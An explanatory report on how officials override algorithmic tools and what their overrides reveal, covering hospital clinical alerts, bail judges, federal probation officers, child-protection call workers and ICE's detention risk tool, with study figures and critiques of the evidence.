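A student researcher at Partners HealthCare in Boston discovered by chance, while going through overrides for another purpose, that the comments were worth reading. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined them systematically in *Cranky comments* (2018). Of the 282 alert rules active in the hospitals' records system, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of these rules and checked them against the charts. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as improvable.

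One broken rule warned that a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. After staff required a number, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol under a different class. Comments on that alert included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". A third rule, which was improvable rather than broken, asked for blood tests in patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops.

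Aaron and colleagues also tried to find the faulty rules without reading everything. They ranked the 120 rules in different ways and counted how many of the top 20 were faulty. Random selection would have found about 12. Ranking by how often an alert drew a comment found only 8, while ranking by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation found 16. A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17, but the researchers thought this gain was too small to justify the extra work.

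The researchers classed a rule as broken if it misfired even once, so the 62 broken rules include some with minor faults. But they did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and comments cannot reveal alerts that should have fired but didn't.

Staff at Boston's hospitals, now called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville later read such comments every working day. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* covers 623,270 override comments from the two organisations between January 2019 and June 2022, all on alerts other than the usual drug warnings. One alert, which again involved carvedilol, warned anaesthetists that a heart surgery patient had received no beta blocker, and a user commented that the patient had. Staff added carvedilol to its list of beta blockers, and the alert fired 97% less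 often.

In another case, clinicians kept objecting to sepsis alerts because they could not see why the alerts had fired. The team added the patient's risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results to the alert text. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians reportedly found them better. A team that looked only at override counts might have switched those alerts off.

Users can also send comments through a feedback link in each alert, which is faster. At one site, a staff member had temporarily set an alert about antidepressants and anaesthesia to fire for every adult, so that it would be easier to screenshot for a document. Someone then moved that version into the live system by mistake. It appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, but complaints arrived through the link within minutes and staff corrected the alert in four hours.

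Some comments contain information intended for someone else. When an alert warned that a patient due for an MRI had a metal implant, some clinicians typed "implant is MRI compatible", evidently expecting the scanning staff to see it, but those staff could not see the comments. Other clinicians typed their passwords into the box, so the team had to build a filter to remove them.

Reading these comments takes time, and Vanderbilt alone collected 85,886 in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to summarise the comments on eight alerts, and had two physicians do the same. Five experts rated the summaries on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. They scored GPT-4's summaries higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for accuracy and usefulness.

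### Vanderbilt's alert clean-up

In 2020, Vanderbilt recruited doctors, nurses and pharmacists for Clickbusters, a programme to review alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes its ten-step process. Volunteers examined an alert's logic, history and the responses to it, read comments or contacted frequent recipients, and reviewed the clinical evidence. They discussed any proposed change with the people it would affect, then tested it before release and monitored it afterwards.

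The organisers turned this into a competition. Volunteers earned points for each stage of the work, with more for alerts that were complicated or fired often, and the winners received gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. There was also a prize for the most clicks removed. This could tempt someone to cut a useful alert, but changes still had to go through the hospital's usual approval process.

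Over two rounds, volunteers reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. They switched off 10, modified 42 and left 32 as they were. In one case, a passive marker beside a child's high blood pressure reading replaced the window that had warned clinicians about it.

The hospital's alerts had been firing 488,425 times a week, and users had accepted 1.5% of them. The changes removed 71,227 weekly firings, about 15%. McCoy and colleagues adjusted this figure for changes in how often unmodified alerts fired, because the pandemic had altered the hospital's work. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the firings removed, more than the other 51 changes combined. Only 42,982 interruptive alerts had fired each week before the programme began, so the medical centre's own news article (VUMC, 2022) is wrong to describe all 71,227 as interruptive.

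The volunteers' instructions included monitoring related measures of care quality, but the published results cover only the number of alerts, so they do not show whether the changes helped or harmed patients.

### A model that proposes changes to the rules

Human reviewers can consider only a few explanations at a time. Siru Liu, Adam Wright and colleagues at Vanderbilt therefore trained a model on users' responses and had it propose changes to the alerts. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, used almost 3 million firings of 139 alerts from 2019 and 2020. Their method had four steps:

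1. For each firing, they recorded the user's response and 2,689 details known beforehand, such as the patient's diagnoses, the department and the user's profession.
2. They trained models to predict whether the user would accept the alert. The best scored 0.919, where 0.5 is chance.
3. They used other software to extract readable if-then rules describing when acceptance was unlikely.
4. They kept the rules that passed several statistical tests and turned each into a proposal not to fire the alert in that situation.

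The researchers illustrate one of these tests with an invented example in which a breast-screening alert fires for 1,000 hospice patients and clinicians accept it 16 times, or 1.6%. The test uses the probability that the true acceptance rate is 2% or lower. If all rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the rate's distribution after these 1,000 cases is Beta(17, 985), where 17 is the number of acceptances plus one and 985 is the number of refusals plus one. This gives a probability of 0.78. A proposal needed a probability above 0.5, and users also had to have refused more than 98% of the alerts it would remove. The probability test protects against proposals based on only a handful of refusals.

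The process produced 1,727 proposals. Liu and colleagues classed 96 of them (5.6%) as helpful. The hospital had already made 76 of these changes in full or in part, and clinicians endorsed the other 20 in interviews. Together, the 96 changes would have prevented 278,807 alert firings, or 9.3% of the total. Two alerts account for 92% of that reduction. One prompted staff to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed, and the other reminded them to finish reviewing a new patient's home medications.

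The share of helpful proposals was low partly because 425 of the 1,727 concerned alerts that the hospital had retired by the time of the evaluation. The 76 matches show that the model reached the same conclusions as Vanderbilt's own reviewers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had often started from the same record of low acceptance. The 20 new proposals are a better test of what the model adds. One was to stop offering advice on starting doses of warfarin in the anticoagulation clinic, where almost every patient already takes it.

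Some of the model's mistaken proposals could have been dangerous. One would have switched off an alert about suicidal patients for clinicians logged in to a psychiatric consultation department, because those clinicians rarely accepted it. Experts replied that the department was irrelevant to whether the alert was appropriate, and that the clinicians might need further training. Another would have dropped a reminder to record children's weights at one hospital, where the experts again suspected a gap in staff training. The model learned only from what users did, so it could not distinguish neglect of a good alert from sensible refusal of a bad one. Liu and colleagues present finding such cases as a second use for the method, because the cases show where staff need help. But the method is safe only if someone with clinical knowledge reviews each proposal.

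### Using evidence that the patient tolerated the drug

Reviewers of allergy alerts can rely less on the doctor's response, because the patient may already have taken the drug. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio studied 101,492 such alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one in ten concerned the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

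The researchers then searched the administration records. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. In 52%, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy, and in 56% the patient received it again under a later order. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts safely, though they did not test this.

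The lower figure has much better support. If a patient received a drug only before the allergy entry, that dose may have caused the reaction that led to the entry. In that case, suppressing the alert would remove a warning the patient needs. A dose given after the entry is better evidence of tolerance, but the records show only that the patient received the drug. The researchers presumed that the patient tolerated it and did not check for a rash or breathing trouble afterwards.

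They could have checked the outcomes, which frequent overrides make unusually easy to do. In the earlier discharge example, the override hid the outcome of following the advice. Here, the alert advises against a drug, so after an override the patient usually takes it, and the chart may show what follows. With 98.9% of alerts overridden, the hospital has outcomes for nearly every kind of patient who triggered one. A rule that suppressed the alert only after a recorded dose with no reaction would have a far stronger basis than one drawn from the overrides.

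We can learn almost nothing from the overrides themselves in this hospital. Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of the patient having received it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of other alerts. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may be overriding automatically, and some doctors told them informally that they pick whichever reason comes first.

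### The alert that was too hard to override

When doctors ignore alerts, a hospital can make the alerts harder to ignore. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding.

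The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already standard. In the other group, the software refused the order, and a clinician who still wanted the drug had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because of these exceptions. For most orders, it worked as an escalation rule that required a pharmacist to see the case.

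The hard stop changed prescribing considerably. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the hard-stop group and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group, where the software only recorded when an alert would have fired. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though a difference remained at the end of the study.

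The ethics board stopped the trial after about six months of a planned seven because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The researchers found no infection or clot in these patients' records that the delays could have caused. But the hard stop had fired for only 52 patients, so one in 13 temporarily missed necessary treatment. Before the trial, the same board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

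The trial's main measure could not have revealed this problem, because the researchers counted giving up on a drug as a desirable response even when the patient needed it. They found the delays only because they also checked every month for unintended effects. They did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so they could not tell whether it did more good than harm.

An ordinary alert lets a doctor who has a good reason continue with the order, and the hospital can study the override later. A hard stop prevents some of those overrides, and the log can then look as if the doctors agreed with the alert. A hard stop may still be right for an order that is almost never justified, but a hospital should first find out how often doctors have good reasons to override.

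### Should a hospital remove an alert that nobody heeds?

A tired doctor may override good and bad alerts alike. An alert's override rate may then depend less on its quality than on how many other alerts the doctor has seen that day, and a hospital that removes the alert may lose a correct warning. The nearly uniform override rates in Alabama make this a serious objection to any clean-up of alerts based on override counts.

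Supporters of clean-ups reply that an ignored alert protects nobody and makes other alerts easier to miss. McCoy and colleagues add that leaving alerts unchanged is not necessarily safe. This argument holds for an alert that users never accept, but most alerts with low acceptance rates still have some effect. Vanderbilt's reminder about home medications had a 2% acceptance rate but fired 625,525 times in two years, so users accepted it roughly 12,500 times. Reviewers need to look at those acceptances before deciding whether to keep the alert, because they may include the cases the alert was meant for.

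The reply also depends on doctors paying more attention when they see fewer alerts. The Seoul data fit that assumption, but doctors there were not randomly assigned to receive more or fewer alerts. Liu and colleagues project that their 96 changes would raise acceptance rates by an average of 16.9% in relative terms, but this increase comes from removing refused alerts from the count. For example, acceptance of the alert about patients arriving in bed would rise from 25% to 38% even if no user behaved differently.

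Data on harm could resolve the disagreement, but few of these studies collected any. The five studies in the systematic review recorded adverse drug events after overrides, and Strom's team recorded delayed treatment. The Seoul study and the studies of the Vanderbilt clean-up and the machine-proposed changes counted alerts and responses. The Boston researchers counted faulty rules, and the Alabama researchers counted doses. None of these studies compared patients' health before and after a hospital removed an alert.

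Until someone does, it makes sense to treat alerts according to how serious a danger they warn about. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, which includes interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one clinician said that false positives were tolerable "for things that are more serious". A hospital can switch off a duplicate-tablet alert on fairly weak evidence, since a mistake would usually do little harm. For an alert about a life-threatening allergy, it should first try correcting the wording or the conditions that trigger the alert, and remove the warning only for patients whose records show that they took the drug without a reaction.

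## Courts, probation and child protection: overrides compared with outcomes

Courts and probation offices routinely record new arrests and missed hearings, so researchers can compare officials' overrides with what happened later, which few of the alert studies did. In the largest studies of bail and probation, overrides made predictions worse on average, although about one in ten bail judges did better than the tool. The evidence from child protection is more favorable to staff.

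### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Selective labels affect bail because only released defendants can commit "pretrial misconduct" (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends). In the hospital example, the same problem left a range of 18 to 118 dangerous discharges per 1,000. Courts can often narrow such a range because their judges work in rotation, so defendants are assigned to judges largely by chance. Each judge then receives a similar mix of defendants, and a lenient judge releases the kind of people a strict judge would have jailed.

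Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing the 800 lowest-scoring defendants out of every 1,000. To assess the tool, researchers need the misconduct rate for all 800, but every judge jails some of them.

| Judge | Low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 560 of 800 (70%) | 10% |
| B | 640 of 800 (80%) | 11% |
| C | 720 of 800 (90%) | 12% |

Misconduct rises by one percentage point for each additional 10% released, so a straight line through the three judges reaches 13% at full release. The tool alone would release 800 people, of whom 104 would therefore commit misconduct. Averaging over the low-scoring people whom the judges released would have given about 11%. That understates the misconduct rate under the tool, because the judges had already jailed some of the riskier people.

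Judge D also releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, but she jails 100 low scorers and releases 100 high scorers instead. If 120 of the people she releases commit misconduct (15%), her overrides have led to 16 more cases than following the tool would have. If 88 do, her overrides have prevented 16 cases. Because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, a judge doesn't look bad just for being lenient. A judge who wanted to release more people, but agreed with the tool about who was riskiest, would have exactly the same result as the tool.

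The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, at least among people arrested at the same time and place. It also assumes that the trend continues to full release, which nobody can observe if every judge jails someone. In the example, the straight line implies that 22% of the 80 low scorers jailed by judge C would have committed misconduct. If the true share were 50%, the tool's rate would be 15.8%, which is worse than judge D's 15%. The extrapolation is safer when some judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

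Researchers must also know what the judges are trying to achieve, or they will count a different aim as a mistake. And the comparison is valid only if judges affect misconduct solely through the choice between release and jail. This condition fails if, for example, one judge sends the people she releases to drug treatment and another does not.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what can be learned without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. They take an existing yes-or-no rule and look for an alternative that makes fewer errors in each of two groups, without widening the gap in how often the groups get a positive decision. Their method fills in every missing outcome in the existing rule's favour. In the hospital example, this means assuming all 100 admitted patients would have been fine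 at home, as the model predicted. An alternative that still meets these conditions must be better whatever the missing outcomes would have been. If none does, the data cannot show whether the existing rule is already among the best.

The economists also derive tests that identify the best available rules more precisely, but these tests assume that the recorded facts account for any link between a person's risk and whether the outcome is missing. That assumption is hard to believe for overrides, which officials often make because they know something that was not recorded. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026 and does not yet apply either approach to real cases.

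### Bail judges who override a risk tool

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared bail judges with a machine-learning model. In simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges worked without the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a judge who sees a tool's advice, and sometimes rejects it, can do better than the tool.

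Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that question using 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode more than half of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

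The setting suits the leniency comparison unusually well. Judges there must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. They also usually decide before the hearing, based on a written report, and the hearing tends to last less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what a judge had seen.

At the release rates the judges chose, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool alone. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

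The basic figures also suggest that a coin could do better than a judge. Of the people whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those they jailed would have committed misconduct if released, which made them much safer on average than the people who were released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free to commit it.

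These results depend fairly little on the extrapolation to defendants whom no one released. Without using the random assignment of judges, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. When they extended the trend no further than the most lenient judge, and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%. Most of the precision therefore comes from having judges of very different leniency.

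### What the better judges did differently

To study the differences, the researchers split the judges into a better and a worse group. The better group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, a looser standard than the one behind the 10% in the headline result.

Judges in both groups overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the tool uses. Years of experience, party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Only having been a police officer showed a clear association, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

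The better and worse judges seem to differ in how they used information that the tool lacked. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

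The worse judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results, however. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the worse judges relied more on money bail. Angelova and colleagues treat every decision as either release or detention. If treatment and supervision prevented some misconduct, part of the better judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is the effect of those conditions.

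The differences between judges persist. When a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one point above the tool's in the first half of their cases, it was on average 0.69 points above it in the second half. But most of the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to know which judges to trust.

Outside pressure also affects overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed the advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon after. Misconduct barely changed. Fewer overrides would be logged in those weeks, even though nobody had learned anything new about the defendants.

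### Probation officers who raise a risk level

In the US federal system, probation officers score each person on 15 risk factors, and the total determines which of four levels of supervision the person is assigned. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers changed the level for 27,480 of them (10.6%), almost always upwards. The researchers checked whether the original or the changed level better predicted an arrest within two years.

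They separated two kinds of override. National policy lists categories of people whose level an officer may change, mainly those convicted of sex offences, but also people with severe mental illness or a pattern of violence, and young people with long criminal histories. To change anyone else's level, the officer must write a justification. A supervisor reviews both kinds. The table gives the accuracy of each set of levels, where 0.5 again means chance.

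| Type of override | People | Original level | Level after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own judgement | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The policy on sex offences caused most of the loss in accuracy. Officers moved 93% of the people it covered to the highest level, which left almost no ranking among them. The overrides that officers made on their own judgment also reduced accuracy, but by much less, so an average over all overrides would make that judgment look worse than it was.

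Officers' reasons help to explain why. More than half of the reasons they gave for discretionary overrides involved factors already included in the score, such as drug use or criminal history, which Cohen and colleagues call double-counting. Some officers may have thought that the score gave these factors too little weight, which is a real disagreement about risk. Others raised the level because a person wore a location monitor or owed fines and would take more of their time. That extra work matters for planning caseloads but has no bearing on whether the risk score was right.

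Selective labels take a different form here. The researchers know whether police rearrested each person, but only under the supervision that the person received. If an officer correctly judges that a man is at risk of reoffending and raises his supervision level, the closer supervision may prevent him from reoffending, and the override then looks like a false alarm in these data.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the changed levels. But both groupings contain the same people, so the overall rate would be the same whatever effect supervision had. An earlier study of the same system, which they cite, found that people with overrides reoffended about as often as others with the same original level. Perhaps the people whose levels officers raised were no riskier than those others, or perhaps they were riskier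 and the extra supervision offset the difference. A court could test which is true by applying only a random half of the proposed increases.

Results elsewhere mostly match the federal result. The review by Cohen and colleagues includes a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which officers changed 237 risk levels and lowered 144 of them. Predictions for those people still got worse, so excessive caution can't be the only problem. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, accuracy also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

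Cohen and colleagues still don't recommend banning overrides. They warn that officers who could not change a level might instead adjust the answers used to calculate the score. Disagreements would then be harder to learn from, because the record would no longer show the original score, as it does after an override.

### Child protection

Call workers at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Selective labels are a problem here too.

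A technical fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) identify bad recommendations without waiting to see what happened to the child. For a time, the software showed call workers some wrong scores, which the researchers could compare with the correct ones. They could then check whether workers were more likely to depart from the wrong scores, and the study is evidence that workers' discretion can make decisions more accurate. It is weaker evidence about overrides when the software is working properly, because a worker who notices that a score makes no sense for a family will not necessarily improve on a correctly calculated score.

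Cheng and colleagues (2022) suggest that call workers' overrides can reduce the racial disparities a tool would produce on its own. In bail decisions, however, the economist Alex Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges varied in how far they followed them. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the tool, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

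The strongest design in this field is the randomised trial described in *Better Together?* (2025). Hundreds of child-protection professionals handled real cases, and the researchers measured the results partly with outside data on children's health. The trial offers evidence that well-targeted investigations reduce child maltreatment. This matters to the debate about overrides because choosing the right families to investigate is of little use if investigations don't protect children.

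A trial of this kind compares staff who have a tool with staff who don't, so it measures the combined effect of the advice and how staff use it, including their overrides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known bail tool, in which giving judges the tool had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' behaviour. To learn whether the overrides themselves helped, researchers also need a comparison with what the tool would have done alone, which again depends on hidden outcomes.

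### What a rule built from all the overrides would learn

If the mid-Atlantic court pooled its overrides and looked for a pattern to add to the tool, the resulting rule would mainly reproduce the habits of the worse judges, because they handled most of the cases. Those judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points relative to the tool, while the better judges lowered it by 1.5 points. The average, an increase of 2.4 points, is not an accurate description of either group.

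Angelova and colleagues came close to testing whether a tool would improve by learning only from the better judges. They trained one model to predict the better judges' release decisions and another to predict the worse judges', using only the facts available to the original tool. They then estimated how much misconduct would follow if a court followed each model. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the original tool. The better judges did clearly better than the model trained on their decisions.

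So whatever made those judges good was mostly missing from the data. Adding details from the written reports improved the imitation only a little, and the estimates are imprecise. A court would probably gain more by recording new facts, such as a defendant's mental health or ability to pay, than by copying anyone's decisions. Researchers have also developed statistical tests of whether a set of overrides contains useful information, and a court should run one before it learns from its overrides.

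The probation records pose a different problem, because just over half of the federal overrides fell under a policy category. A model trained on all of them would learn to raise the level of nearly everyone convicted of a sex offence. This pattern might look like the experience of thousands of officers when it came from one instruction from above, and a later change of policy would not remove it from the model. The override record therefore needs to show whether an officer was applying a policy or making a judgement. Some agencies have changed a tool to match its overrides without first checking whether the overrides were right.

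Agencies still have reason to allow overrides. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should be able to depart from a recommendation when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. The hotline fault is a good example of a data error. An escalation rule could send both kinds of case to a person, for instance when the software's inputs conflict with the case file, and leave routine cases to the tool. Its success would depend on how well anyone can define "unusual" in advance.

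### Is a new arrest the right test?

In all the bail and probation results, an arrest counts as evidence of a bad decision. Criminal Legal News points out that police make arrests when no crime has occurred, that many crimes lead to no arrest, and that arrests are more frequent where police patrol more. A judge might sensibly discount the record of a man from a heavily policed neighbourhood. If police then arrest him again for something trivial, the researchers count the judge's decision as a mistake. The tool learned from similar records, so some of its measured accuracy may come from predicting where police patrol.

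Angelova and colleagues partly address this by counting only missed court dates, which don't depend on patrols in the same way, and their results were similar. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. Cohen and colleagues counted an arrest for any felony or misdemeanour, so an arrest for shoplifting counted as much as one for rape. This measure is especially weak for judging the policy on sex offences, whose defenders wanted to prevent rare and very serious crimes. However, Cohen and colleagues cite research in which the original score predicted violent reoffending among people convicted of sex offences.

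A more basic objection is that officials may have other legitimate aims. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city have one legal objective, but sentencing judges may weigh several. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. The tool did not improve public safety as its designers expected. Those overrides were errors if the judges misjudged the risk. But if they knew the risk and thought that a 19-year-old deserved a shorter sentence, a later arrest doesn't prove them wrong, and a developer who "corrected" the tool or the judges would be using a prediction to decide a moral question.

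The same problem is worse in child protection when researchers use removal from home as the outcome. The child-protection system itself decides on removals, usually after an investigation, so a call worker who screens a family in makes removal more likely because someone will visit. A removal can then seem to confirm the worker's decision even if the child was safe, and a decision to screen out a child in danger may count as correct because nobody visited. Health records from outside the agency, such as those in *Better Together?*, avoid much of this circularity, but they can miss neglect that never brings a child to a doctor and the distress that a needless investigation causes a family.

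## When officials' overrides changed the tool, and what the law now requires

In January 2014, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the scoring of its detention tool, partly so that officers would override it less often. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release, so it could not tell whether the officers had been right. Researchers have since obtained the memo and the scoring tables through freedom of information requests, so this case of overrides becoming rules is unusually well documented. A British visa tool and a Dutch benefits model also drew on officials' past decisions in general, not only their overrides.

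### ICE's detention tool

ICE piloted the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in 2012 and introduced it nationally in January 2013. The tool recommends whether to hold a person while their immigration case continues. It rates danger to public safety as low, medium or high by adding up points for criminal history, and rates flight risk the same way using factors such as family ties and earlier deportations. In the original version, the tool used the two ratings to recommend release or detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), or referred the case to a supervisor with no recommendation. It recommended detention without bond only for people whose deportation charges made detention mandatory and for people who had returned after an earlier removal order. An officer records whether they agree with the tool, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Anyone who overrides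 the tool must give a written reason.

Officers overrode the tool 49,861 times in 228,095 cases (21.9%) between July 2012 and December 2013, according to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. The tool made no recommendation in 41,971 of the 228,095 cases. Without them, the override rate was about 27%.

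Officers objected most often to low ratings. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. In a version of the tool ICE used around the 2012 election, officers objected to 32.6% of low public safety ratings and 17.8% of high ones. In the version it used before the 2016 election, the figures were 20.3% and 1.7%.

Some of those officers may have known something the score missed, but politics also seems to have affected their objections. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president on 26 September 2016. Officers objected to 26% of low ratings over the 44 days around that date, but to 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the next day. The people in custody are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in two days. The size of the jump is doubtful, though, because the average rate of objection to low ratings in those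 weeks is only 7.4% according to a statistical model in the same paper.

### Changing the scores to reduce overrides

*Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) quotes the memo that ICE headquarters sent to its field offices in January 2014. The memo documents overrides as a cause of this change. ICE wanted the tool to match its priorities and the decisions officers were already making, and it expected a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

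The new scores made some recommendations harsher. Under the first version, a recent conviction for drug possession scored 2 points. If a person had no other offences and a low flight risk, the tool rated their danger to the public as low and recommended release. ICE raised the score to 4 and lowered the top of the "low" band from 4 to 3. The tool then rated the same person a medium danger and referred the case to a supervisor.

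Some of the changes were more lenient. The tool had previously referred people with no criminal record and a medium flight risk to a supervisor, but it now recommended releasing them. ICE also made it easier to get a low flight risk rating and reduced the points for petty theft. Even so, the share of people rated a low risk to public safety fell from 39.7% before the changes to 21.0% in the following period, although shifts in whom ICE arrested may explain part of the drop.

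ICE told the inspector general that its changes in August 2013 and January 2014 had cut the override rate from 21.9% to 7.6%. The changes probably explain only part of the drop. Koulish and Calvo show that officers' objections had already fallen from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, while ICE was using a single version of the tool. One of the August 2013 changes also made the "detain" decision automatic in expedited removal, a fast-track form of deportation. Field offices could then skip the usual approval steps, which left fewer occasions for anyone to disagree.

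A low override rate is a poor goal. Between February 2015 and October 2016, ICE detained 91.5% of people without bond. A tool that recommended detention without bond for everyone, regardless of their circumstances, would have had an override rate of 8.5%, close to the 7.6% that ICE had reported as an improvement.

The DHS Office of Inspector General said ICE could have studied other outcomes, such as how many people absconded after a recommendation to release them and how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had decided to hold. ICE replied that it had not designed the tool to predict judges' rulings, and that its main aims were consistency, transparency and agreement with policy. It added that some overrides were "not only expected, but even desirable". This is a reasonable response on judges' rulings but a weak one on absconding, since the tool rates the flight risk of everyone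 it scores.

### The changes of 2015 and 2017

Koulish and Evans divide 454,891 decisions into three periods, according to the main changes in the tool.

| Period | Reason on record for the change | Released | Detained with bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | First version | 10.4% | 16.4% | 73.2% |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | Fewer overrides, closer fit with priorities | 8.0% | 14.2% | 77.8% |
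| February 2015 to October 2016 | New enforcement priorities | 5.7% | 2.7% | 91.5% |

In 2015, ICE rewrote the scores to match new deportation priorities that President Obama's administration had announced in November 2014, which included people who had recently entered the country. Entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. A person who lived with close family, had a stable address, had a citizen spouse, owned property and had served in the armed forces could subtract one point for each, which left 9 points and still a high rating. Most other facts about flight risk, such as having a lawyer or having broken earlier release conditions, no longer counted.

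The tool also stopped recommending bond. Among people in the New York area whose detention the law did not require, ICE set bond for 559 in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The change to the tool very probably caused most of this decline, given how steep the decline was and how closely the two coincided.

The slower fall in releases is harder to attribute. A statute required detention for about 18% of the people in the national data, whatever their risk. In a sample of cases, more than half faced expedited removal or reinstatement of an old deportation order, and the tool recommended detaining nearly all of them. If ICE arrested more people like these over time, releases would have fallen under any scoring system.

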